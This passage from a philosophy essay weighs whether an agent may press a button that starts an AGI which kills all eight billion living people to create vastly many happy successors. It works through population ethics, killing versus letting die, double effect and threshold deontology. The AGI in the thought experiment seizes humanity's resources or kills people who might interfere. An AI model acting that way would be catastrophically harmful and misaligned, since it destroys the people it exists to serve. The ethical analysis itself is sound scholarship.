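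Shiller does not think anyone may force this on the people now alive against their wishes, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could dwindle over several generations, with artificial progeny for company, and he would even allow small communities of humans to remain for the sake of diversity. The ban on force is a stronger reason not to press the button than the condition about low cost. Eight billion deaths are a low cost compared with a large enough population of successors, so an agent who remembered only Shiller's principle might persuade himself to press the button.

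Shiller's argument also does little to refute Narveson's slogan, because it concerns which future people there should be, given that there will be some. A person can agree that we should have the happiest successors we can and still see no reason to have successors at all. If there would be no future people unless the agent pressed the button, the agent has to decide whether there should be any, and Shiller's comparison with global warming does not help with that.

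### Whether a person can be replaced

On the total view, someone else's life can make up for the well-being lost when a person dies. Peter Singer has long tried to explain why this might be true of some creatures but not others. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), he argued that an animal with no awareness of itself is replaceable, meaning that it can be permissible to kill it painlessly if another comes into existence whose life will be at least as good as the rest of the first one's would have been. He later accepted that the same holds for human newborns. But he held that persons are different, because they know they have a future and want to live it, and someone else's birth does not satisfy that want.

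McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, concludes that Singer's defence of persons fails. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart noticed the weak point when he reviewed the book. Singer was then a preference utilitarian, so he judged acts by how far they satisfied preferences. If other people's preferences can outweigh a man's desire to live, Hart asked, why can't the preferences of new people outweigh it too? An agent could kill the man and create someone with an equally strong desire to live, and on Singer's theory nothing would be lost.

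Singer replied that a new desire is like a debit in a ledger, and that satisfying it only brings the account back to zero. People don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. On this view, creating new people and satisfying their desires would not offset the unmet desires of those who died.

The idea that satisfying a desire only cancels a debit works for thirst, but McMahan argues that it can't account for a good life. If it were true, the best possible life would come out at zero, any frustrated desire would put a life below zero, and nobody should have children. Singer avoided this conclusion by adding other goods, such as happiness and friendship, that make lives worth starting. But if those goods can outweigh all the desires that a new person will fail to satisfy, enough of them can presumably outweigh one existing person's desire to go on living. Singer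 could block this by giving desires absolute priority over the other goods, but then those goods could no longer justify having children. He has since become a hedonistic utilitarian, but McMahan thinks this makes no difference to the problem.

McMahan believes that we have a reason to create happy people, but a weaker one than our reason to benefit people who exist. He compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating someone who will live to 60. Each choice provides 60 years of good life, but he finds it hard to believe that the reasons are equally strong. The strength of someone's interest in staying alive depends on how good the rest of their life would be and how closely their present mind is connected to their future one. Both are usually much greater for an adult than for a newborn or a non-self-conscious animal. So the reason not to kill a person will nearly always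 outweigh the reason to create a single better-off person in their place.

This rules out replacing people one for one, but not replacing them with a much larger number of people. McMahan says that a very large number of better lives could outweigh even a strong interest in living, which is one of his reasons for rejecting every form of utilitarianism. He relies on constraints against killing to rule out such replacement. But he doubts that any constraint is absolute, and allows that replacing a person might in principle be permissible in extreme conditions. He adds that this may never be so in practice, but the certain case is about as extreme as conditions could be.

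### Longer lives or more lives

Arrhenius asks whether a theory of value could give existing people better protection, and he starts with a case that involves no killing. In one outcome, five billion people live for 100 years each, and then another five billion do the same. In the other, the first five billion live for 200 years each and nobody follows them. Every year of life is equally good, so both outcomes contain the same total wellbeing. They are therefore equal in value on the total view, but many people would prefer the outcome with longer lives.

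On a critical-level view, those people are right. The value of a life is its well-being minus some positive level, so a new life improves the world only if its well-being is above that level. We subtract the level twice as many times for the outcome with ten billion lives, which makes that outcome worse. Arrhenius thinks this is the right answer for the wrong reason. The view would give the same answer even if the two outcomes had no people in common, in which case the shorter lives would not make anyone worse off than they might have been.

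Another theory, which he calls comparativism, addresses that complaint. It adds up everyone's well-being and then makes a deduction for each person who is worse off than they could have been. It makes no deduction for people who never come to exist. This looks like a promising account of what is bad about the button, since pressing it would lead to a deduction for every present person, while leaving it unpressed would lead to none for the successors who would then never exist.

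Arrhenius shows that enough new lives can outweigh existing people's losses even if a theory deducts those losses from total well-being. Suppose ten people can each have a life worth 10, for a total of 100. Alternatively, they can each have a life worth 1, and 200 more people will exist with lives worth 1. The second outcome contains 210 units of well-being, but the original ten lose 9 units each, so the theory deducts 90. That leaves 120, which is still more than 100. If the theory deducted more for each loss, it would take more new people to outweigh the losses.

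The deduction could have absolute priority, so that no amount of new happiness could make up for any harm to someone who exists whichever option we choose. In an example from Arrhenius, we would then have to choose a vast future population with lives barely worth living over an equally large one with wonderful lives, just to spare one existing person an extra pinprick. Few people who want to protect the living would accept this.

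### A worked example

Suppose each of the eight billion people alive today has a lifetime well-being of 80 if the agent does not press the button, and 40 if the agent does. Pressing also creates 10¹⁶ people, each with a lifetime well-being of 50. If the agent does not press, there are no later generations.

| View | If the agent does not press | If the agent presses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 6.4 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | Press |
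| Person-affecting view | 6.4 × 10¹¹ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | Do not press |
| Critical level of 60 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | −10¹⁷ | Do not press |
| Average view, counting only these people | 80 | Just under 50 | Do not press |

On the total view, eight billion people each lose 40 units, for a total loss of 3.2 × 10¹¹ units. New lives at level 50 make up for this once there are 6.4 billion of them, fewer than the number of people who die, and every further life is a net gain. Giving extra weight to the losses of existing people, as McMahan and the comparativists do, changes the verdict only if each unit they lose counts for more than about 1.5 million units of happiness in new lives. With 10³⁰ successors, the weight would have to be more than 10²⁰.

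On the critical-level view, each present person counts for 20 if they live and −20 if they die, and each new person counts for −10. The new people account for nearly all of the bad result, and for the fall in the average from 80 to just under 50. The critical-level and average views would both rule out creating these people even if nobody had to die for it, but would support killing everyone to create them if they lived at level 90 instead of 50. Only the person-affecting objection to the button is based on what happens to the people it kills.

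The critical level also creates a serious problem, because it can make adding miserable people better than adding a larger number of moderately happy ones. Adding 10¹⁶ people at level 50 makes the world worse by 10¹⁷ units, while adding 100 trillion people in misery, at level −100, makes it worse by only 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion and regards it as a decisive reason to reject the critical-level view.

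Some person-affecting views cannot give the verdict in the table. On one such view, adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse, so an imagined outcome in which nobody dies and 10¹⁶ new people exist at level 10 is no worse than leaving the button alone. The same people exist if the button is pressed, but each present person is 40 units worse off than in the imagined outcome and each new person is 40 units better off. There are 1.25 million new people for every present one, so if equal gains and losses count equally, pressing is better than the imagined outcome. Pressing then cannot be worse than leaving the button alone, because the imagined outcome would have to be worse too.

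So a view on which new lives are neutral may not imply that killing everyone makes the world worse, as long as enough happy people come into existence at the same time. Mogensen's *Do not go gentle* quotes Broome, who calls this sort of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out bad things. To reach the table's verdict, one has to compare the two available outcomes, counting only the people who exist in both, and ignore what follows from comparisons with a third. That again means denying the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the two-button case, the denial only saved a slogan about having children, but here a person-affecting view needs it to imply that the world is worse when everyone dies.

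### Counting the rest of the universe

The average view counted against pressing because the average included only the present people and their successors. A person who cares about average well-being has no obvious reason to leave out the dead, animals or any inhabitants of other planets. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that including them can change the verdict. They use the term "background population" for everyone who exists regardless of what the agent does.

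Let the background population contain Z individuals with an average well-being of z, and let the agent's choice add n people with a total well-being of T. The overall average is then

z + (T − nz) / (Z + n).

If Z is much larger than any n the agent could choose, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the average view's ranking depends on T − nz. This is the formula for a critical-level view whose critical level is z, the average welfare in the rest of the universe.

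The total view is additive, meaning that it finds the value of a world by adding up a separate contribution from each individual, so a large enough population outweighs any loss. Non-additive views seemed to avoid this conclusion. The average view, for example, does not by itself give special importance to huge numbers. But Tarsney and Thomas prove that some other non-additive views also come to resemble additive ones as the background population grows. Views on which each extra life adds less value than the one before come to resemble a critical-level view. Several views that value equality come to resemble prioritarianism, an additive view that gives more weight to benefits for people who are badly off.

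In the worked example, the background population does not have to be very large. If its average well-being is zero, just over 4.8 billion individuals are enough to reverse what the average view implies, because including them lowers the average from 80 to 50 if the agent does not press the button. Past human beings might be enough by themselves. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If we treat that as the number of the dead and suppose that their lives averaged 30, the overall average is about 34 if the agent leaves the button alone and about 50 if the agent presses it, so an average utilitarian who counts the dead should press.

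The background is probably much larger than this. Tarsney and Thomas count only mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs, assume that 100 billion were alive at any time, and get about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. Counting all vertebrates over the last 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Some people will think a mouse should count for less than a human in the average. If each mammal is weighted by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, using the figures for mice throughout, the background is still equivalent to 2.3 × 10¹³ humans.

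They also calculate how much this matters for decisions about extinction. Suppose we can either ensure that 10¹⁷ people come to exist at well-being level 2, or raise the well-being of 10 billion present people from 1 to 1.5. With no background population, ensuring the future population is about twice as important as the improvement on the average view. With a background of 10¹³ individuals at level zero, it is about 4,000 times as important, and with 10²⁰ such individuals, about 40 million times. The background can have a large effect even if it is smaller than the future population, as long as it is much larger than the present one.

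An average utilitarian could avoid this result by counting only those whom the choice might still affect, which would exclude the dead. The comparison for the button would then return to 80 against 50. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also lead people with the same values to work against each other. If two fully informed agents follow the restricted view and choose one after the other, they can end up with an outcome that both rank below another they could have had. A further reply is that most decisions leave wild animals largely unaffected, so even the near future contains a background population of perhaps 10¹³ mammals. This reply is less convincing for the button, since an AGI that uses up the planet's resources might not spare the animals.

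The average well-being of the background matters as much as its size. If the background consists mainly of small wild animals with short lives, its average is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. The average view then agrees almost exactly with the total view that the agent should press the button. If most individuals in the universe belong to alien civilizations, nobody knows the average. If those civilizations averaged 70, the average view would oppose pressing the button no matter how many people at level 50 it created.

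## Whether pressing kills or merely lets die

An agent who accepts that the successors' happiness outweighs eight billion deaths may still refuse to press the button, on the ground that killing is harder to justify than letting die. Pressing it looks like a clear case of killing. But small changes to the story make this less clear, and the leading accounts of the distinction disagree about which of these altered cases count as killing.

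The case could take at least four forms. In the first, the agent starts an AGI that kills as mechanically as a falling boulder. In the second, the agent finds the AGI already running and doesn't switch it off. In the third, the agent removes a safeguard they installed earlier, which had stopped the AGI from harming anyone. In the fourth, the agent starts an AGI that thinks it over and decides for itself to kill.

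### Four accounts of the difference

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philippa Foot held that an agent does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to it, or by keeping that sequence going when it would have stopped. An agent allows harm by removing a barrier that would have stopped the sequence, or by failing to intervene. On her account, starting the AGI is killing, and leaving the off switch alone is letting die. Taking away the safeguard is also letting die, which is surprising, since the agent dismantles a working protection.

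Warren Quinn asked whether an action or an inaction most directly explains the harm. Starting the AGI and dismantling the safeguard are both actions, so both count as killing. Leaving the off switch alone would normally count as letting die, but Quinn made an exception. He imagined a passenger on a train that is on its way to rescue some drowning people. The passenger sees someone tied to the track ahead and could stop the train, but he lets it run on because he wants to reach the drowning people. Quinn thought this passenger kills the person on the track, because the train's motion serves his purpose. If he had some other reason for not stopping the train, and would not have minded if someone else stopped it, he would only be letting the person die. An agent who leaves the AGI running because he wants the vast future is like the passenger who wants the train to keep going, so on Quinn's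 account he kills everyone by leaving it running.

Jonathan Bennett distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by considering all the ways the agent could have moved. The agent does the harm if most of those movements would have avoided it, and allows the harm if most would have led to it. By this test, pressing a button or dismantling a safeguard is killing, because few of the possible movements would do either, while leaving an off switch alone is letting die, because few would reach the switch.

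Frances Howard-Snyder found a problem with this test. In her example, an assassin named Sassan shoots his victim while a second assassin watches, ready to fire if Sassan hesitates. Almost anything Sassan could do would end with the victim dead, so on Bennett's test he merely allows the death, although he pulled the trigger. Bennett replied that the relevant harm is the victim's dying at that moment, which most of Sassan's alternatives would have delayed. Howard-Snyder then changed the example so that the second assassin would have killed the victim at exactly the same time. The test would give an equally strange answer about an agent whose rivals would all be sure to press the button if he did not, because it would imply that he merely lets everyone die when he presses it.

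Fiona Woollard asks whether the agent's behaviour is part of Foot's sequence or only a background condition. On her account, a fact about what happens, such as a finger pressing a button, can be part of the sequence, but the absence of something usually can't, so leaving the off switch alone is letting die. She makes an exception for the absence of a barrier that belongs to the victim. Removing the safeguard is therefore killing if it belonged to the people it protected, and letting die if it belonged to the agent.

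| Account | Starting the AGI | Leaving the off switch alone | Removing one's own safeguard | Starting an AGI that chooses to kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Killing | Letting die | Letting die | Morally the same as killing |
| Quinn | Killing | Letting die, unless the agent wants what the machine will bring | Killing | Perhaps an exception |
| Bennett | Killing | Letting die | Killing | Perhaps outside the distinction |
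| Woollard | Killing | Letting die | Depends on whose safeguard it is | Perhaps outside the distinction |

### Safeguards and old mistakes

On Foot's treatment of barriers, whether pressing the button kills or lets die would depend heavily on how the button is wired. Jonathan Schaffer points out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet by removing a barrier. The button could likewise release a latch that holds the AGI back, and it is hard to believe that this would turn killing into letting die. Samuel Rickless, who defends a view like Foot's, discusses a similar case in which someone opens a trapdoor under a man with a noose around his neck. He answers that opening the trapdoor starts a new threat, because nothing was threatening the man beforehand. Releasing a dormant AGI would also start a new threat, but releasing one that was already trying to get out would not. Rickless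 also suggests that removing a barrier can look like killing because we imagine a malicious agent, such as an enemy who pulls away a firefighter's net. But the agent at the button is not malicious, and releasing the AGI still looks like killing.

Jeff McMahan's test seems better. He holds that removing a protection merely allows harm if the agent provided it and it either needs more from the agent to keep working or is not yet in operation. Otherwise, removing it is doing harm. An agent who has to enter a code every morning to keep the AGI contained lets people die by ceasing to enter it. But if the agent built a wall that stands by itself and is already holding the AGI back, taking it down kills the eight billion people it protects, and having built it does not give the agent the right to do so.

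The version with the off switch also changes if the agent started the machine himself. Suppose he pressed the button yesterday and can still stop the AGI before anyone dies. The nearest example in the literature is a woman who poisoned a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it. Jason Hanna thinks she must give the warning even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, so failing to warn is worse than ordinary letting die. But she may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. If failing to warn were as bad as killing, she would be allowed to, since she would be killing one person to avoid killing five. Leaving the AGI running therefore seems to fall between killing and letting die. Unruh argues in *Letting Climate Change* that climate change has the same structure, because people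 have already set harm in motion and must decide whether to stop it.

### When the AGI makes the decision

Quinn suggested that the rule against doing harm might not cover remote harms that are "more directly traceable to the wrongful agency of persons more immediately concerned". *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh 2020) notes that Bennett and Woollard also set aside some harms that come about through another person's free choice. An agent might hope to use this as a defence, arguing that he only built the AGI that did the killing.

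In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) give an example that counts against this defence. An arms dealer can sell weapons to a dictator who will use them to murder civilians, and who will buy them elsewhere if the dealer refuses. It seems clear that the dealer should refuse. Since the civilians will die either way, the natural explanation is that selling the weapons would make him an active party to the murders, even though the dictator chooses to commit them. They also quote Foot, who wrote that having someone killed is not strictly killing him but "seems just the same morally speaking".

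This must have some limit, or parents would be guilty of their children's crimes. Unruh proposes that a harm counts as the agent's doing only if it was reasonably foreseeable or followed directly from the act, so a mother has not poisoned anyone if her child grows up to be a poisoner. But when the outcome is certain, the agent knows that the AGI will kill everyone, so on this proposal the deaths are his doing.

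The defence fails whether or not the AGI is a moral agent. If it is not, no other wrongdoer intervenes between the press and the deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a sealed box containing millions of mechanisms that nobody understands. Anyone who presses its button, knowing that someone will die as a result, kills that person. If the AGI is a moral agent, it commits mass murder, but its guilt need not reduce the guilt of the person who knowingly created it to do so.

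Frances Kamm's ambulance example supports the same conclusion. A community considers buying an ambulance whose AI will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients inside. Buying it seems wrong, even though no human driver decides to run anyone over. Woollard thinks the responsibility of people who design and use such machines depends partly on conventions that do not yet exist. Those conventions could matter when a designer takes reasonable care and the machine does something unexpected, but it is hard to imagine one that would excuse an agent who presses the button when it is certain to kill everyone.

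### What refusing does to future people

If the agent does not press the button, the 10³⁰ successors never live, but on Broome's reasoning none of them is worse off for it. They are not harmed on Unruh's broad account either. It holds that people are in a harmed condition if they are badly off or lose well-being, and someone who never exists is not badly off and has no well-being to lose. Refusing to press also does not let the successors die, since they are never alive.

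This makes the button very different from a rescue. In one of Foot's examples, a driver is hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide, but he can reach them only by running over someone who is blocking the path. Most people think he must not drive on, even though the five will then drown and each of them has a serious complaint. The distinction between killing and letting die explains why these complaints don't justify running someone over. Someone who rejects the distinction will compare five deaths with one, and will probably tell him to keep driving.

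Rejecting the distinction between killing and letting die gives no reason to press the button. Even if killing is no worse than letting die, pressing the button leads to eight billion deaths, while leaving it alone leads to none. A defender of pressing it must also show that failing to create a happy person is at least somewhat like failing to save one. The total view implies this, but nothing in the debate about killing and letting die does.

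Some philosophers think that coming into existence can benefit a person. They must still address what MacAskill and Mogensen call the harm-benefit asymmetry, which they take from Shelly Kagan. Kagan noticed that if Foot's driver drove on, he would actively save five people as well as kill one, so the distinction between doing and allowing cannot by itself explain why he must stop. We also need to assume that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to give others equally large benefits. On that assumption, one unit of happiness for a successor does not make up for taking a unit from someone alive, but this leaves open whether a great many units would.

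If people who never exist can't be victims, then the descendants humanity would otherwise have had aren't victims of the button either. Pressing it prevents them from ever living, but that harms none of them, and only the people alive now have a complaint about being killed.

The off-switch version can be harder. Suppose the AGI has not yet killed any humans but has already created a million conscious successors who would die without it. Switching it off would kill the million, while leaving it on would let eight billion people die. A constraint against killing usually protects the people alive today, but here it would count in favour of leaving the AGI running.

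### Means and side effects

The doctrine of double effect concerns whether the agent intends the deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it can be permissible to cause a death as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but killing an innocent person for the sake of that end is generally forbidden. Traditional Catholic versions of the doctrine forbid it absolutely. The distinction between intended deaths and side effects is separate from the one between doing and allowing. A man who watches a child drown so that he can inherit the child's money intends the death but only allows it. A driver who swerves into one person to avoid hitting several kills someone without intending to.

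Whether the deaths in the button case are a means or a side effect depends on how the AGI kills. If people starve because it needs the land, water and energy they live on and takes them, their deaths are a side effect. The deaths contribute nothing to the vast future, which would arrive even if people somehow survived on stored food. But if the AGI kills people because they might interfere, their deaths are a means, since getting rid of them is part of how the plan succeeds.

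The AGI might also turn people's bodies into raw material. A defender of pressing could argue that the AGI needs only their atoms and that their deaths are incidental. The surgeon who cuts up one visitor to save five patients could likewise say that he needs only the organs and would be glad if the visitor survived without them. To condemn the surgeon, the doctrine of double effect has to treat using up someone's body as close enough to intending their death, and it would then condemn pressing the button in this case too.

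The agent might accept that the AGI kills as a means but insist that he only foresees the killing and wishes there were another way. That defence is weak if he presses the button because he expects the AGI's plan to succeed, because he is then relying on the killings, much like someone who hires an assassin and regrets that it is necessary.

The agent may be wrong to cause the deaths even if they are a side effect. Foot's driver doesn't need the person on the path to die, since that person is only in the way, but most people still think he must not drive on. The agent who lets an AGI take everyone's food and water is in a similar position. Double effect also requires the good to be in proportion to the harm, and anyone who denies that new lives can make up for deaths will say the successors' happiness doesn't meet that condition.

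A better precedent for pressing might be a variation on the trolley case in which a bystander, instead of the driver, can turn the trolley away from five people and towards one. Many people think the bystander may turn it, although this kills someone as a side effect. But the bystander redirects an existing threat, while pressing the button creates one. Kamm adds a case with five people on each track, where it seems clear that the bystander must not turn the trolley. This suggests that killing is harder to justify than letting die, since otherwise it would not matter which five died.

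Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the bystander version of the trolley problem, later decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley. Few bystanders would turn it onto themselves if they could, and she thought that sacrificing a stranger instead was like stealing someone's wallet to give to charity. A human agent who presses the button does die along with everyone else, but his willingness to die does not entitle him to kill eight billion other people.

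### Is killing really worse?

In 1975 James Rachels tried to show that the distinction between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes to the bathroom planning to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water, and leaves him to die. Rachels expected readers to agree that Jones is no better than Smith. If so, he argued, killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and other factors must explain why most killings are worse.

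Kamm doubts that the two men are morally equivalent. She thinks that if killing the man responsible would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Scott Hill points out that Jones has a choice between killing and letting die, whereas Smith can't simply let his cousin die. To make the comparison fair, Hill adds a third man who finds the boy drowning and chooses to kill him anyway. He thinks this man is worse than both Smith and Jones. Kagan objects more generally that a difference that doesn't matter in one pair of cases may matter in another, because moral factors need not simply add up.

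Quinn's reply is the most useful here. He thought killing is harder to justify than letting die, which leaves open whether an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified letting die. He compared this with the right to keep people out of one's home, where the police may enter for reasons that would not justify an ordinary citizen in entering, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as a burglary. Smith and Jones both lack any justification, so their conduct can be equally bad even if killing usually needs a stronger justification than letting die.

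We can construct a similar pair for the button. One man presses it. Another arrives intending to press it, finds that someone else already has, and walks past the off switch without using it. If the two men are equally bad, that is a reason to condemn the second, but not to excuse the first. Both differ from an agent who leaves an unpressed button alone, because nobody dies as a result of his choice.

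Barnett, whose case for faster AI development appeared earlier, describes his ethics as a mix of personal attachments and broader utilitarian concerns. He does not find the distinction between acts and omissions very compelling, particularly in arguments about AI. Yet in comments on an online forum, he says a government does harm if it forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medical breakthroughs, and that this is "fundamentally different" from choosing not to advance medicine. He compares forcibly stopping them to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. He thinks the difference matters a lot for assigning blame and for deciding what to call a harm.

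These statements are in tension but need not contradict each other. A consequentialist can think that two acts with equally bad results are equally wrong and still have good reasons to blame one agent more. A reader replied to Barnett that a surgeon who abandons a patient halfway through an operation also does harm, although he uses no force. McMahan's test explains Barnett's own example better than force does, because the gunman blocks help that someone else was providing. But by that standard, an agent who takes away the food that keeps people alive also harms them. If blocking a future cure counts as harm, it is hard to see why pressing the button would not.

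### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who takes the constraint against doing harm seriously should do as little as possible. In their example, driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg, so the drive may well cause one person to be born instead of another. That person will affect further conceptions, and the changes will spread through later generations.

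Some of the people who exist because of the drive will kill others in car accidents. The average American motorist is involved in three or four accidents over a lifetime, and about three accidents in every thousand are fatal. A hundred extra motorists would therefore be involved in about one fatal accident in total. The drive will also prevent deaths, since some dangerous drivers will never be born. Over many generations, it might cause thousands of deaths and prevent thousands of others, and we have no reason to expect either number to be larger.

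To show how the constraint applies to such a gamble, they imagine a pair of enchanted dice. Rolling them pays a dollar and is about as likely to kill someone as to save a life. A person who believes in constraints should not roll the dice, because the chance of saving a life does not make up for the chance of killing. The same seems to apply to the drive. Deaths and rescues will also follow if the person stays at home, but then the person only allows them.

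The argument works only if actively saving people has no extra value that cancels the extra badness of killing. The defence of this premise is an example in which you can use a dose of medicine to save one person or let someone else use it to save five. You should obviously let the other person use it, so saving people yourself has no great extra value.

Suppose each killing counts as 10 against an act, each death it merely allows counts as 1 against it, and each life saved counts as 1 in its favour, whoever saves it. A drive to buy milk that indirectly causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 scores −9,000, while staying at home and allowing the same numbers of deaths and rescues scores 0. The benefit of having milk is too small to make up the difference. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* adds that assuming the indirect effects of our actions are slightly beneficial overall would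 not help. If the drive saved 1,100 people instead of 1,000, it would still score −8,900.

If this argument succeeds, anyone who refuses to press the AGI button because pressing is killing should also refuse to go shopping. That is absurd, so the usual constraint against killing must be wrong as it stands, and the agent would need another reason not to press.

We can't dismiss the deaths as unforeseeable, because we do foresee that people will die, even though we don't know who. Unruh compares this to pouring an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually become poisonous. We also can't ignore all outcomes below some fixed probability, because a risk small enough to ignore when it threatens one life may be far too large to ignore when it threatens a million.

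Another reply is that staying still can also be a way of doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until they suffocate, you have killed them. MacAskill and Mogensen accept this, and they are not completely sure that their argument favours sitting motionless. But they think such cases are unusual, and that if the constraint didn't require sitting motionless, whatever it required instead would be almost as unattractive.

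Their own solution is to devote one's life to improving the far future, so that the reasons for an act are on the same scale as its unpredictable harms and can outweigh them. The agent at the button could also claim to be acting for posterity, but this solution does not settle whether the far future can outweigh eight billion deliberate killings. The harms of everyday life are unpredictable and come with a similar number of unpredictable rescues, while the button's deaths are certain and we could in principle list the victims by name.

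Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, gives a much less demanding answer. She argues that when an act does not increase anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In her thesis she illustrates this with a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge. Ann exposes the drivers below to a new danger if she puts a rock where there was none. If she instead replaces an existing rock with one equally likely to fall, she may change who is hit but does not increase anyone's risk. The drive to the supermarket is like replacing the rock, since any given future person is as likely to live longer as to die sooner because of it.

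The ambulance with the on-board AI looks like a counterexample, because it reduces everyone's overall risk of death and still seems wrong. Unruh replies that we have to consider each kind of harm separately. The ambulance increases the risk of being run over, and better medical care does not cancel that. A product that caused one cancer and prevented another would be objectionable for the same reason. This reply depends on how finely we divide harms into kinds. If death in traffic counted as a single kind, the ambulance might reduce the risk of it. Still, her answer explains better than the other replies why we may go shopping, and it doesn't require everyone to live for posterity.

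In the certain case, Unruh's view leaves the constraint at full strength, because pressing the button raises every present person's risk of dying now from almost nothing to certainty. The constraint's strength depends on what would happen if the agent didn't press. If a rival will certainly press an identical button a minute later, the agent who presses first still kills eight billion people, but takes only a minute of life from each. Unruh thinks harming people is easier to justify when they would have suffered the same harm anyway. So if pressing first would give the successors much better lives, this agent has a far stronger case than one who could have left everyone alive.

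## Whether the ban on killing gives way when enough is at stake

If pressing the button kills eight billion people, an agent who wants to press it has to argue that the constraint against killing gives way when enough is at stake. Many people who would never kill one stranger to save two others would reconsider if killing him saved a million. The button seems to offer far more than a million lives, but it would create those people rather than save them. Whether creating them could override the constraint depends partly on what makes killing wrong.

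### What the constraint protects

The simplest ground for the ban is each person's right to life, which applies however the AGI kills people. Frances Kamm connects such rights with dignity. *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (Johnson 2019) explains her idea that people are more "inviolable" the more circumstances there are in which others may not harm them, and that greater inviolability means greater dignity. If agents were allowed to kill whenever killing did more good, everyone would have less dignity.

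Another ground, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, is that nobody may use a person as a mere means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which it is wrong to use someone's body, labour or talents without their consent, even to benefit others. The test is whether the plan would have worked without the victim. The surgeon uses the visitor, because he could not have saved his five patients without the visitor's organs. The driver who turns the trolley does not use the person on the side track, because he would have saved the five workmen just as well if that track had been empty.

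By that test, most versions of the button don't use anyone either. An AGI that takes everyone's land and water could have built its civilization on an empty planet. So could an AGI that kills people because they might interfere, although those deaths count as a means under the doctrine of double effect. Only an AGI that turns human bodies into raw material clearly uses its victims. Philosophers who rely on the ban on using people say that killings that use nobody are usually wrong because of their consequences. But on the total view, the consequences of pressing are very good. An agent who held that view and recognized no constraint except the ban on using people could therefore starve eight billion people without thinking it wrong. This is a strong reason to think that the ban on killing rests on more than the ban on using people.

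A third ground is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People object to principles on their own behalf, and it is hard to think of a stronger objection than the one every present person would have to a principle that allowed pressing the button, since it would take away the rest of their life and give them nothing in return.

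Not every imagined contract protects the living, though. The economist John Harsanyi argued that the parties to a social contract would choose utilitarianism. If the parties included everyone who might ever live, and none knew who they would turn out to be, 10³⁰ possible successors would outnumber the present people by about 10²⁰ to one, and self-interest would favour pressing the button. The contract protects the living only if merely possible people are not parties to it.

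### Absolute constraints and thresholds

An absolute constraint holds whatever the consequences. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", but in the button case justice requires not pressing, which keeps everyone alive. Absolutism is harder to accept if a hidden nuclear bomb will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person, because the absolutist has to let the million die. Neither Elizabeth Anscombe's view of such cases nor Bernard Williams's would be much use to someone who had to decide. Anscombe thought that a truly moral agent would not even consider the torture. Williams thought that such situations lie beyond morality and that people in them simply act.

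Threshold deontologists hold that the constraint against killing binds only until enough is at stake. Rawling's *Deontology* calls this a threshold constraint, as opposed to an absolute one. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended the idea in a 1989 article on torture. According to Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore thinks that one may not kill an innocent person to save two or three others, but that with enough lives at risk the killing becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory. Good consequences override the constraint more readily when they avert something horrible than when they merely make people very well off. This difference matters a great deal here, because pressing the button averts nothing horrible for anyone.

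A threshold can be fixed or sliding. If a fixed threshold lies at 1,000 lives, ordinary weighing of consequences might take over completely once more than 1,000 lives are at stake, so it would be permissible to kill 900 people to save 1,001. With a sliding threshold, the good required grows with the wrong done. If more than 1,000 people must be saved for each person killed, killing 900 would be permissible only to save more than 900,000. The sliding version is more plausible for mass killing, since it is hard to see why the 900th victim should have less protection than the first.

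Victims and beneficiaries may also differ in moral status, a complication Shelly Kagan has examined. He thinks animals have rights, but weaker ones than people have, so a smaller good can justify harming them. A defender of pressing the button might argue that the successors would stand as far above us in moral status as we stand above mice. Even if that were true, it would show only that their interests would count for more once they existed, not that anyone owed it to them to create them.

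### Is every threshold arbitrary?

Alexander's best-known objection is that nobody can say where the threshold lies. If an agent may torture one innocent person to save 1,000, why is the threshold 1,000 and not 900 or 2,000? Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, imagines a series of cases in which terrorists will kill their hostages unless someone commits a murder. Murdering one person to save one hostage is wrong, but most people who accept thresholds think it is permissible to murder one to save 400. Somewhere in between, the act changes from wrong to right, but there seems to be no reason for the change to come at 27 hostages instead of 28, and the difference between right and wrong ought not to be arbitrary.

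Ellis argues that appealing to a wise person's judgement does not help, because judgement needs a basis and nothing about the 27th hostage could provide one. He contrasts this with breaking the speed limit to get a heart patient to hospital. People disagree about when that is justified, but speed limits exist to protect life, so the reasons for keeping them and for breaking them are of the same kind. A constraint against murder is not supposed to be a device for reducing the number of deaths, so there is no obvious way to weigh it against lives saved.

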